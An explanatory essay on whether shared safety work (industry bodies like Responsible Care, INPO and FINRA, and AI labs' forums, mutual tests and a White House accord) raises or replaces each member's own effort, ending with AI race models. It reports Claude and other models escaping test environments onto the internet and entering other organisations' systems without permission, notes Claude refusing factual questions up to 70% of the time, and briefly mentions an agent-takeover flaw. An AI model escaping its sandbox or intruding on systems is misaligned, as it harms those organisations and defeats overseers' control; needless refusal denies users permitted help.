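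Membership could also make a weak security programme look better than it is. Insurers consider ISAC membership when they offer cyber insurance, so a government might join mainly to satisfy its insurer and ignore the alerts.

Researchers could learn more from the statewide memberships than from the mass departures. When a state buys membership for all its towns, they gain access without choosing or paying for it. Researchers could compare these towns' later security spending with that of similar towns just across a state border that lack statewide membership. The comparison would be imperfect because states that buy membership probably help their towns in other ways too. But it would be fairer than comparing the governments that left with those that stayed, since many left for lack of money.

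## Do industry standards bodies raise members' effort or replace it?

Membership in an industry body seems most likely to raise a company's own effort when others inspect its work and a poor result has consequences for the company. Where members grade themselves, a careless company can use the group's reputation to hide its carelessness. Most such bodies also publish standards that anyone can use, member or not, and these raise a different problem.

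### Who writes a standard and who waits

Like the curl library, a written standard is a shared resource, and companies are tempted to let others write it. Weiss and Toyofuku (1996), in *Free-ridership in the standards-setting process*, studied 10BaseT, a standard that let office computer networks run over the kind of copper wire used for telephones. They set criteria for free-riding, gathered data on the case, and found free-riding both during the drafting and later, in the market for products built to the standard.

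The main expense of drafting a standard is participants' time. In 2000 a contributor to the mailing list *CAD CAM EDM DRO* described work on a faster network standard, for which more than 200 people attended four-day meetings six times a year for two to three years. That is at least 4,800 working days a year, or about 20 people employed full time, not counting work between meetings. The contributor called this an extreme example and said the participants' employers bore the whole cost. The IEEE 802.3 Working Group now maintains that family of standards, and its *802.3 membership list* includes staff of chip makers such as Broadcom and Nvidia and of the phone company China Mobile.

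People without an employer's backing often can't afford to take part in standards work. *A Proposal for a Revision of ISO Modula-2* (2020), which is about a programming language, complains that they must pay for their own international travel and that most national standards bodies charge individuals prohibitive fees. The meetings can also be frustrating, because newcomers reopen questions that earlier participants had settled.

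Companies that send people to standards bodies get something in return. *Exploring Security Economics in IoT Standardization Efforts* (2018) describes a standard for wireless lighting that Philips, Osram, GE and others began developing in 2010. Participants learned from one another's engineers and could keep track of what their competitors knew. Other companies waited until the standard was finished and then sold products that worked with it, such as wireless dimmer switches. They paid nothing towards the drafting, but a dimmer switch makes the lights it controls more useful, so the companies that drafted the standard probably gained too.

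Standards work is most at risk of underfunding when it gives no single participant an advantage. In *Financing the Standards Development Process*, Spring and Weiss (1994) tried to separate the parts of the process that private companies will pay for from those they will underfund, and suggested a role for government in the second. Companies will probably underfund the search for weaknesses in a security standard's design, as they did the search for weaknesses in OpenSSL's code.

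Some standards bodies recover their costs by selling copies. ANSI's *The Myth of Free Standards* argues that free copies would remove the main source of funding for standards work and widen the gap between those who contribute and those who don't. Organisations that sell standards have a financial interest in this argument, and the IETF operates without charging readers. Charging also discourages small companies from reading security standards, which leaves their customers less safe.

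### What a written standard does to a company's own work

A good standard replaces some of its users' work, and usually should. Companies are safer using an encryption standard that many experts have examined than inventing their own. But somebody still has to turn the standard into working code. The specification for the heartbeat feature required programmers to discard messages with a false length. The flaw was in OpenSSL's code, which didn't do this, although one person had helped write both the specification and the code.

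A common standard can also weaken a company's incentive to improve its product. Suppose improving a design costs $6 million and brings $10 million of extra profit. A company with its own design keeps the $10 million, so it makes the improvement. If two companies share a design and each gets half the profit, neither will spend $6 million to gain $5 million, although together they would be $4 million better off. Cabral and Salant (2007), in *Evolving Technologies and Standardization*, reach this conclusion in a model of competing firms whose technology is still developing. They argue that such firms may choose incompatible standards, giving up the convenience of a common one for faster progress.

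This argument is about research on the shared design, so it applies less to the everyday work of protecting a company's own systems. A standard can increase that work by setting a minimum. Most standards are voluntary, but the World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively* points out that they become binding when a law or contract includes them. A bank could require its suppliers to meet a security standard and stop buying from those that don't. The standard then works like Varian's standard of due care, although a company that would otherwise have done more may decide the minimum is enough.

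### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

A company can also present its membership of an industry body to customers, insurers and officials as a sign that it is careful. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice that the US chemical industry's main trade association adopted in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

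A trade association that imposes a code risks losing members, because companies can enjoy many of the association's benefits, such as lobbying, without joining. According to Jennifer Nash, who has studied these codes, only associations in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy have imposed them.

Every member of the chemical association had to adopt the code, which contained over 100 management practices. It told companies what procedures to have and left them to choose their own targets. The section on pollution required continuing reductions in waste without saying how large, and a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each member graded its own progress once a year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The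 association could expel members that ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996, using a sample of 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

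US plants above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, using the number of pounds that a plant can spill before it must take emergency action. This threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type:

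E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

where s is the plant's size, measured in employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are estimated separately for each branch of the industry in each year. A plant's score is the difference between its actual emissions and E*, put on a standard scale, so a plant with a positive score is dirtier than others of its size and type. A company's score is the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

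In 1990 the members were larger, better known and dirtier by this measure than other companies. Over the next six years they improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied on companies that joined or left, and few did.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the programme, while members kept improving at about their earlier rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that hadn't joined. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

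Members may have made slow progress because dirtier companies, which most needed a good reputation, were the ones that joined, and they would have been slow to improve anyway. Or joining may have eased the pressure on companies, so that they reduced their own effort. King and Lenox also raise the possibility that members reported their emissions more carefully and so only looked dirtier.

### Later studies and outside certification

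Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations. They objected that King and Lenox had estimated plant size partly from unreliable data. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might report 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method relies on the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. If Dow Chemical joins because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing the Louisiana plant with similar non-members should then show the effect of membership itself. This assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up another. The assumption is doubtful for companies whose engineers share methods, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested it.

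A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership did not reduce pollution for a given number of employees. In an early draft, some versions of the analysis found that membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%, more than the average plant's annual improvement of 6%. The published estimate is larger, about 16%. This is the best evidence that companies used membership as cover for reducing their own effort. But the draft reports that, before any adjustment, members' pollution fell faster than non-members', by 11.8% a year against 2.6%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the correction for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't.

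From 2005 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required independent auditors to certify each member's management system and to renew the certificate every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

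Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, because serious accidents are rare and a plant's emissions often stay flat for years and then drop when it installs new equipment. Still, the results are what one would expect from the kind of audit the council chose. The auditors check that a company has procedures for setting and pursuing environmental goals, so a company can pass with modest goals.

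The American Chemistry Council now says that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits, and it publishes its members' progress. These figures can't show whether the programme works, because they include no comparison with non-members. They can also change quickly between editions. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) gave a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, a period in which the number of plants reporting them rose 14%. The 2025 edition gave a 6% fall since the same year.

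### Inspections by the nuclear industry

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a much better reputation. US electricity companies founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open there, and the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the lesson never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

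One of INPO's first tasks was to stop that happening again. US plants were producing several thousand reports of unusual events each year, and screening them all would be expensive for any one company, according to a document on the website of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator. INPO screens the reports centrally and passes on the significant ones. Each company then has to work out whether the same thing could happen at its own plant. Central screening replaces tedious work that dozens of companies would otherwise duplicate, and makes their remaining engineering work more useful.

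INPO also inspects the plants. It covered 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The inspection teams include staff on loan from other companies. These inspectors know where a plant's managers are likely to cut corners, and they take home ideas for their own plants. INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. The industry's chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing.

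A poor grade also costs a company money. The companies own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. A contributor to a 2012 discussion among nuclear workers wrote that a good grade keeps the insurance rate lower and "the regulators off your back". This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people inside the plants knew the benefits of a good grade.

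Unlike INPO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a reactor. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored its fellow members therefore risked government action.

Reactors ran much better after INPO's founding. US plants produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year in 1980, and about 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from an average of about seven a year to less than one. Nuclear industry leaders told the commission investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill that self-regulation had transformed safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010).

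It's impossible to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every company that ran a reactor joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and when some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, owners gained a strong reason to keep reactors running. The steady fall in shutdowns began well before the 1990s, so competition is a poor explanation for the early gains, but this timing doesn't help separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

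INPO has also missed safety problems or failed to get them fixed. EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* reproduces part of a congressional audit of Salem, Millstone and Cooper, three plants with long histories of uncorrected safety problems. All three declined despite the NRC's oversight, and INPO inspected the companies that owned them.

Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition opposed to a reactor in New York state, complained to a senator that INPO kept its reports from the public and had no duty to share them with the NRC. INPO's usual defence is that plant staff speak more frankly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. The coalition also complained that the NRC had handed some of its monitoring to INPO and did not want to duplicate INPO's work. If so, INPO's shared inspections had reduced the regulator's own effort. That would be a serious loss, because fear of the regulator is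 part of what makes those inspections effective.

### FINRA and its brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees US brokers, has more formal power over its members than INPO has. Federal law requires almost every firm that buys and sells shares and bonds for the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels has to stop doing so. Its members, a little over 3,000 firms, pay fees based on their revenue, staff numbers and trades.

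FINRA writes rules for its member firms and examines the riskiest every year and the others at least every four years. It can fine a firm or bar an individual from the industry for life. Each firm must also write down how it supervises its staff and test those procedures every year, and its chief executive must certify that they exist. This resembles Responsible Care's yearly self-assessment, except that FINRA's examiners later check whether the firm's account is true. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

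Some critics think FINRA is too soft on the firms that pay for it. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, is based on FINRA's public database of brokers and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA has since adopted a rule under which firms with unusually many past offenders may have to set money aside. FINRA's defenders can add that outsiders could count the offenders only because FINRA publishes their records, which INPO and Responsible Care have never done for their members' failings.

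FINRA also failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud, although his firm was a member. FINRA said the fraud took place in an advisory business outside its authority, but its own review found that examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. The SEC missed the fraud too, so public oversight did not guarantee detection.

Brokers tend to make the opposite complaint, that FINRA is harsh and answers to nobody. It keeps the fines it collects, which could tempt it to impose more. FINRA replies that it doesn't budget for fines or tie staff pay to them, and that it may spend the money only on certain purposes, such as educating investors. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, that FINRA could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges were concerned that a private body should not be able to close a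 business on its own authority.

FINRA membership is compulsory, so nobody can compare members with similar firms outside it, and FINRA's effect on how much care its members take is as hard to measure as INPO's.

### What makes a badge worth having

| Body | Who belongs | Who checks a member | Cost of a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Companies that choose to | The member itself | Almost none |
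| Responsible Care, since 2005 | Companies that choose to | Outside auditors of its procedures | Possible loss of its certificate |
| INPO | Every company running a US reactor | Inspectors, some from other members | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, possible closure by the regulator |
| FINRA | Almost every broker serving the public, by law | FINRA's examiners | Fines or expulsion |

Studies of Responsible Care after 2005 suggest that outside checking alone is not enough. INPO's inspectors judge how a plant is run, and their grade affects what the company pays, whereas the chemical auditors mostly checked whether a company had a system. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, announced a safety programme that would draw on both the nuclear and the chemical industries and use independent auditors to measure performance, according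 to NEI Nuclear Notes (2011). Those two models have very different records, so the important choice was what the auditors would measure.

Compulsory or universal membership also matters, because companies with something to hide benefit most from a voluntary badge. Universal membership removes the choice of whether to join, but customers then can't use the badge to tell which members are better.

INPO's members also had an unusually strong interest in one another's safety. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the Deepwater Horizon commission, which wrote that an industry's reputation and perhaps its survival depend on its "lowest-performing members". This is close to the weakest-link case, in which each company loses by tolerating a careless one. Chemical companies shared a reputation as well, but King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect it by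 improving public opinion without improving the plants. Nuclear companies had less room to do that because the NRC could inspect the plants itself. They were also few, and regulation limited competition between them, so helping a weak member didn't mean helping a rival.

The commission wanted an oil industry version of INPO to supplement government enforcement, not replace it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a standards body without government oversight, so it would lack the support of government enforcement.

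## What safety work do AI labs share?

AI labs share warnings about weaknesses in their models, a little money for outside research, published methods and testing tools, and occasionally access to each other's models. The British and American governments provide testing that the labs don't pay for. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord at the White House, but nearly everything in it concerns each company's work on its own models.

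| Pool | Who pays | What participants put in | What outsiders get free | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Support for joint projects, with no set amount | Published reports, but not members' warnings | The members themselves |
| AI Safety Fund | Four labs and several donors | Voluntary gifts | Whatever the funded researchers publish | The fund's managers, who choose the projects |
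| Published research and tools | Whoever releases them | Nothing | Everything released | Anyone able to repeat the work |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | Each tester | Access to its own models | The published results | The two labs |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | Access to models, by agreement | Published results and some tools | The government |

### The Frontier Model Forum

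Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to the founding announcement, a member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and be willing to support joint projects. These conditions don't specify how much a member must do after joining.

The Forum presents its 2025 agreement on exchanging warnings as a way to make sharing easier. The agreement requires less of a company than the Cyber Threat Alliance's daily quota did. But the Forum is small, so a member that shared nothing would be much easier to notice than in the US government's far larger indicator programme. Outsiders don't receive the warnings, but anyone can read the Forum's reports on subjects such as testing models for biological risks.

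Events in 2026 raise doubts about how well the warnings work. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. All three companies joined the Forum before it made its agreement.

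A detailed warning from the first lab to notice the problem would have let the others check whether their own test environments were sealed. They may have received such a warning and failed to act on it, or several incidents may have occurred before anyone noticed the first. The disclosures don't show which happened. The US nuclear industry responded to a similar failure by having INPO screen every plant's reports.

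The Forum funds independent researchers mainly through the AI Safety Fund, which it announced in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The money came from the four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund mainly supports work on better ways to test models for dangerous abilities. The announcement gave only the combined total, so the labs' share is unknown.

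The fund's opening total is small beside the labs' finances. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), about 3,000 times as much. The total is also less than the $12.5 million that AI and cloud companies gave to open-source security in a single announcement in March 2026.

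The comparison with OpenAI's fundraising is rough, because the $30 billion would pay for computers, salaries and everything else the company does. It would be fairer to compare the labs' contributions to shared safety work with their spending on the safety of their own models. But much of what they contribute is staff time and published research, which the fund's total doesn't include.

### Published research and testing tools

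Labs also publish safety research that competitors can use for free, even if those competitors publish none themselves. In July 2025, for example, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly argued that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning, which can reveal an intention to misbehave.

Some of the research comes with software. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to hold simulated conversations with a model and look for bad behaviour. In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a program for running the same tests on different models.

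These tools are public goods, like curl and OpenSSL. But while an encryption library does a bank's encryption for it, a lab that uses a shared testing tool still has to run the tests, decide whether a bad result matters, and change the model.

Labs also choose what to publish. A lab can publish a method for finding bad behaviour without losing much to its rivals, but a method that makes models both safer and more useful may be worth keeping private. Published research therefore gives only a partial picture of what the labs know. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance had a similar choice about what to share.

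### Tests of each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could study how the models themselves behaved.

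The tests found weaknesses in both companies' models. In one set of factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests, but judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own overall.

An outside tester is useful because it brings tests that the developer didn't think of, or didn't build the model to pass. The two labs are direct competitors, so each had a reason to look hard for the other's faults, but each might also have gone easy on its rival in the hope of similar treatment. Publishing the results reduces that risk a little, since other researchers can test the same models.

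Neither company could get the other's tests without opening its own models, so the exercise was harder to free-ride on than published research. The models were already on sale, though, so the results could improve later versions but came too late to stop an unsafe release. The exercise also depended on good relations between rivals. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing.

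### Testing at public expense

Government institutes also test labs' models. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million, roughly ten times the AI Safety Fund's starting amount. In August 2024 its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

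OpenAI says, for example, that in 2025 the American institute's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the model could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Taxpayers paid for the search, and OpenAI paid for the repair, which needed engineers who knew the system.

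A test like this mostly benefits the lab and its customers. Other labs gain only if the institute publishes the method or passes on the lesson, and it may be unable to do either without exposing a company's secrets. A public institute can therefore give each lab valuable help while adding little to what labs learn from one another.

The Commerce Department now manages a voluntary process for reviewing AI models and has reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to sources cited in Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). The department also houses the government's AI safety centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

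The centre is supposed to be independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about that independence. Customers and other governments may rely on the centre's judgment instead of testing a model themselves, and political pressure would make that judgment less reliable for all of them.

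### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to go beyond the Forum by creating a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called that month for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

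According to Stan, the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The Authority is modeled on FINRA, which oversees US brokers. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They hope to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

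The biggest open question is what the Authority could do to a lab that ignores its standards. The reports don't describe any definite enforcement powers. Brokers have to belong to FINRA, but no law would require a lab to join the Authority or to leave the market if the Authority expelled it.

Some large developers may stay outside a shared standards body. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against creating one (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). The three companies behind the plan could still publish their testing standards, and Meta could use them without helping to pay for them. Meta would then be free-riding on the drafting, but its use of the standards would probably be good for safety. It would be worse if Meta, or any other lab outside the standards body, used no comparable tests.

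### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" begins from the idea that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and should make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this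 monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and see that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and update them as models improve, which is the accord's only clear contribution to shared safety work.

The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed to several. SpaceX took part for xAI, which it owns. The deadlines below come from the White House statement, as reported in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

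| Commitment | Date | Own effort or shared pool? |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Own effort |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Own effort |
| Announce a plan for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Own effort |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Own effort |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 | Own effort |
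| Meet other companies regularly to write shared standards | None | Shared pool |

The dated commitments could raise a lab's own effort if it had no such team or auditor before. A lab that already had both could meet several of the commitments without changing anything. The findings go to the company's board, and the four layers don't require the lab to share them with other labs.

Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check against. The Standards Authority, which is supposed to certify auditors, may not exist by then either. Each company will therefore probably choose its own auditor before the industry has agreed on what auditors must be able to do.

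Auditors under the accord must judge whether controls are "operating as intended", a stronger test than Responsible Care's audits of procedures. But each company decides what it intends, and the minimum standards due in January are internal, so a company with modest standards could pass as easily as one with demanding standards. The administration has also set no date by which auditors must finish, so a signed contract would be enough to meet the December deadline.

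### Missing a deadline

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. It is unclear what would happen if a company failed to comply, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. For the last deadline, companies promised only to try to hold their board meetings by 31 January, so a company that tries and fails has still kept its promise.

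Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, and other administration officials told Curi that the companies still face legal risks, because outside audits and direct reports to boards have severe implications under securities law, comparable to traditional government oversight. This is plausible up to a point. If an auditor tells a board about a dangerous fault and the company tells investors that all is well, investors may have grounds to sue.

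However, securities law protects investors from being misled. It doesn't require a company to make a safe model, and a company that honestly disclosed a serious risk might satisfy it. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus already warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The legal threat is also probably weaker for companies without publicly traded shares, which don't have to report to the public as often, and OpenAI has said it will delay its share offering.

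The government might act in other ways. In October the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force has 120 days to make recommendations to the president, so if a company missed its January date, the administration would be deciding at about the same time whether to recommend firmer rules. The accord says it may make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Trump has also considered a ten-person board to police AI safety, though he didn't say who would sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

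Incident reports to the task force could help every lab if somebody removed confidential details and shared the lessons. If the reports stayed within the government, each lab could still learn only from its own accidents and whatever its rivals chose to disclose.

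## Does shared safety work lower each AI lab's own?

There is no good evidence that AI labs have cut their own safety work because they share some of it. Formal models point to a different danger, in which labs keep up their safety work but respond to shared safety advances by developing faster. Depending on the model, the faster development cancels none, some or all of the added safety.

### How labs' safety efforts combine

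The table sorts AI safety work by the three effort cases and adds a fourth kind, work that the shared pool makes more valuable. The sorting is based on reasoning about each kind of work, because nobody seems to have measured how labs' efforts combine.

| Safety work | How efforts combine | Likely effect of a bigger pool on a lab's own effort |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a new alignment method | Best shot | Lowers it, since one good method serves everyone |
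| Writing tests and incident reports | Total effort | Lowers it, since other labs' tests do part of the job |
| Blocking misuse | Weakest link | Little, unless the least careful lab improves |
| Fitting a shared method to one's own model | Complement to the pool | Raises it, since a better method makes the work more useful |

An alignment method is a way of getting a model to act as its developers intend. When one lab publishes a good method, rivals gain little from inventing another that does the same job, so their researchers can work on something else, and mostly should. New tests are more useful because each may catch a failure that the others miss. But a lab that can run its rivals' tests for free has less reason to write more of its own.

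Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try one company's model after another until one complies, so a lab that exceeds the industry's lowest standard adds little to public safety. But this weakest-link reasoning fits imperfectly because models differ in ability. If only the strongest model could help with a particular attack, its developer's safeguards matter most, whatever the other labs do.

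Fitting published methods to its own model is the work a lab most needs to keep doing, and the availability of shared methods is no reason to stop. But the people who do this work may also develop new methods, so a lab that closed its alignment research team because good methods were free might lose the staff who knew how to apply them.

Blomquist and colleagues apply the three cases mainly to governments. They propose concentrating resources on a few hard technical problems, because one breakthrough could benefit everyone. For weakest-link risks, they suggest basic safety measures and monitoring in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI.

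### Cutting safety work and speeding up

Suppose a shared method halves the chance that a given model causes a serious accident. A lab could cut its own testing until the chance is back where it started. Or it could keep its testing the same and release a more capable, riskier model sooner. An auditor who looked only at safety budgets would notice the cut in testing but miss the earlier release.

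Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Seatbelts are a common example, since a driver who feels protected may drive faster. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, notes that risk compensation usually cancels only part of a safety improvement. It expects the effect to be worse with AI because companies will take extra risks to beat their rivals.

### A race with a shared safety method

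*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses its level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The enmity e is 1 if a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

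Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all teams take the same level of precaution s. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, where e is the enmity between teams. But each of the n teams already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. These effects balance at s = μ/(en). With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, four-fifths of races end in disaster. If there were two teams with half as much enmity, they would take every precaution.

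Armstrong and colleagues left out shared safety research, but it is easy to add. Suppose someone publishes a method that reduces the danger of skimping, so that the chance of disaster is k(1 − s), where k is less than 1. The same calculation then gives a chance of success of kμ/(en). If this is less than 1 − k, the teams take no precautions at all, and the chance of success is 1 − k. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the results are:

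| Share of the danger that the method removes | Precautions each team takes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| One fifth | 0.25 | 60% |
| Half | 0 | 50% |
| Three quarters | 0 | 25% |

The weakest shared method makes the race more dangerous, because each team loses less by skimping on safety and so skimps more. A method that removes half of the danger leaves the overall risk unchanged. The strongest method makes the race safer because the teams have no precautions left to drop. In this model, skimping on safety and going faster are the same choice, so shared safety work both lowers each team's own safety effort and speeds up the race.

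A later model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, which Modeling Cooperation turned into a web tool, gives similar results. Companies choose how safe and how capable to make their systems, and a safety breakthrough known to all of them can leave the systems they release as risky as before. Only large breakthroughs are sure to reduce the risk, unless companies already build the most capable systems they can. Oddly, this implies that safety research helps most when companies are careless.

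According to Modeling Cooperation, an increase in total risk like the one in the table's second row requires restrictive assumptions, including that the method works at every level of performance, and is highly unlikely in practice. It is much more plausible that competition could cancel out a modest safety improvement.

### How much safety the speed-up might cost

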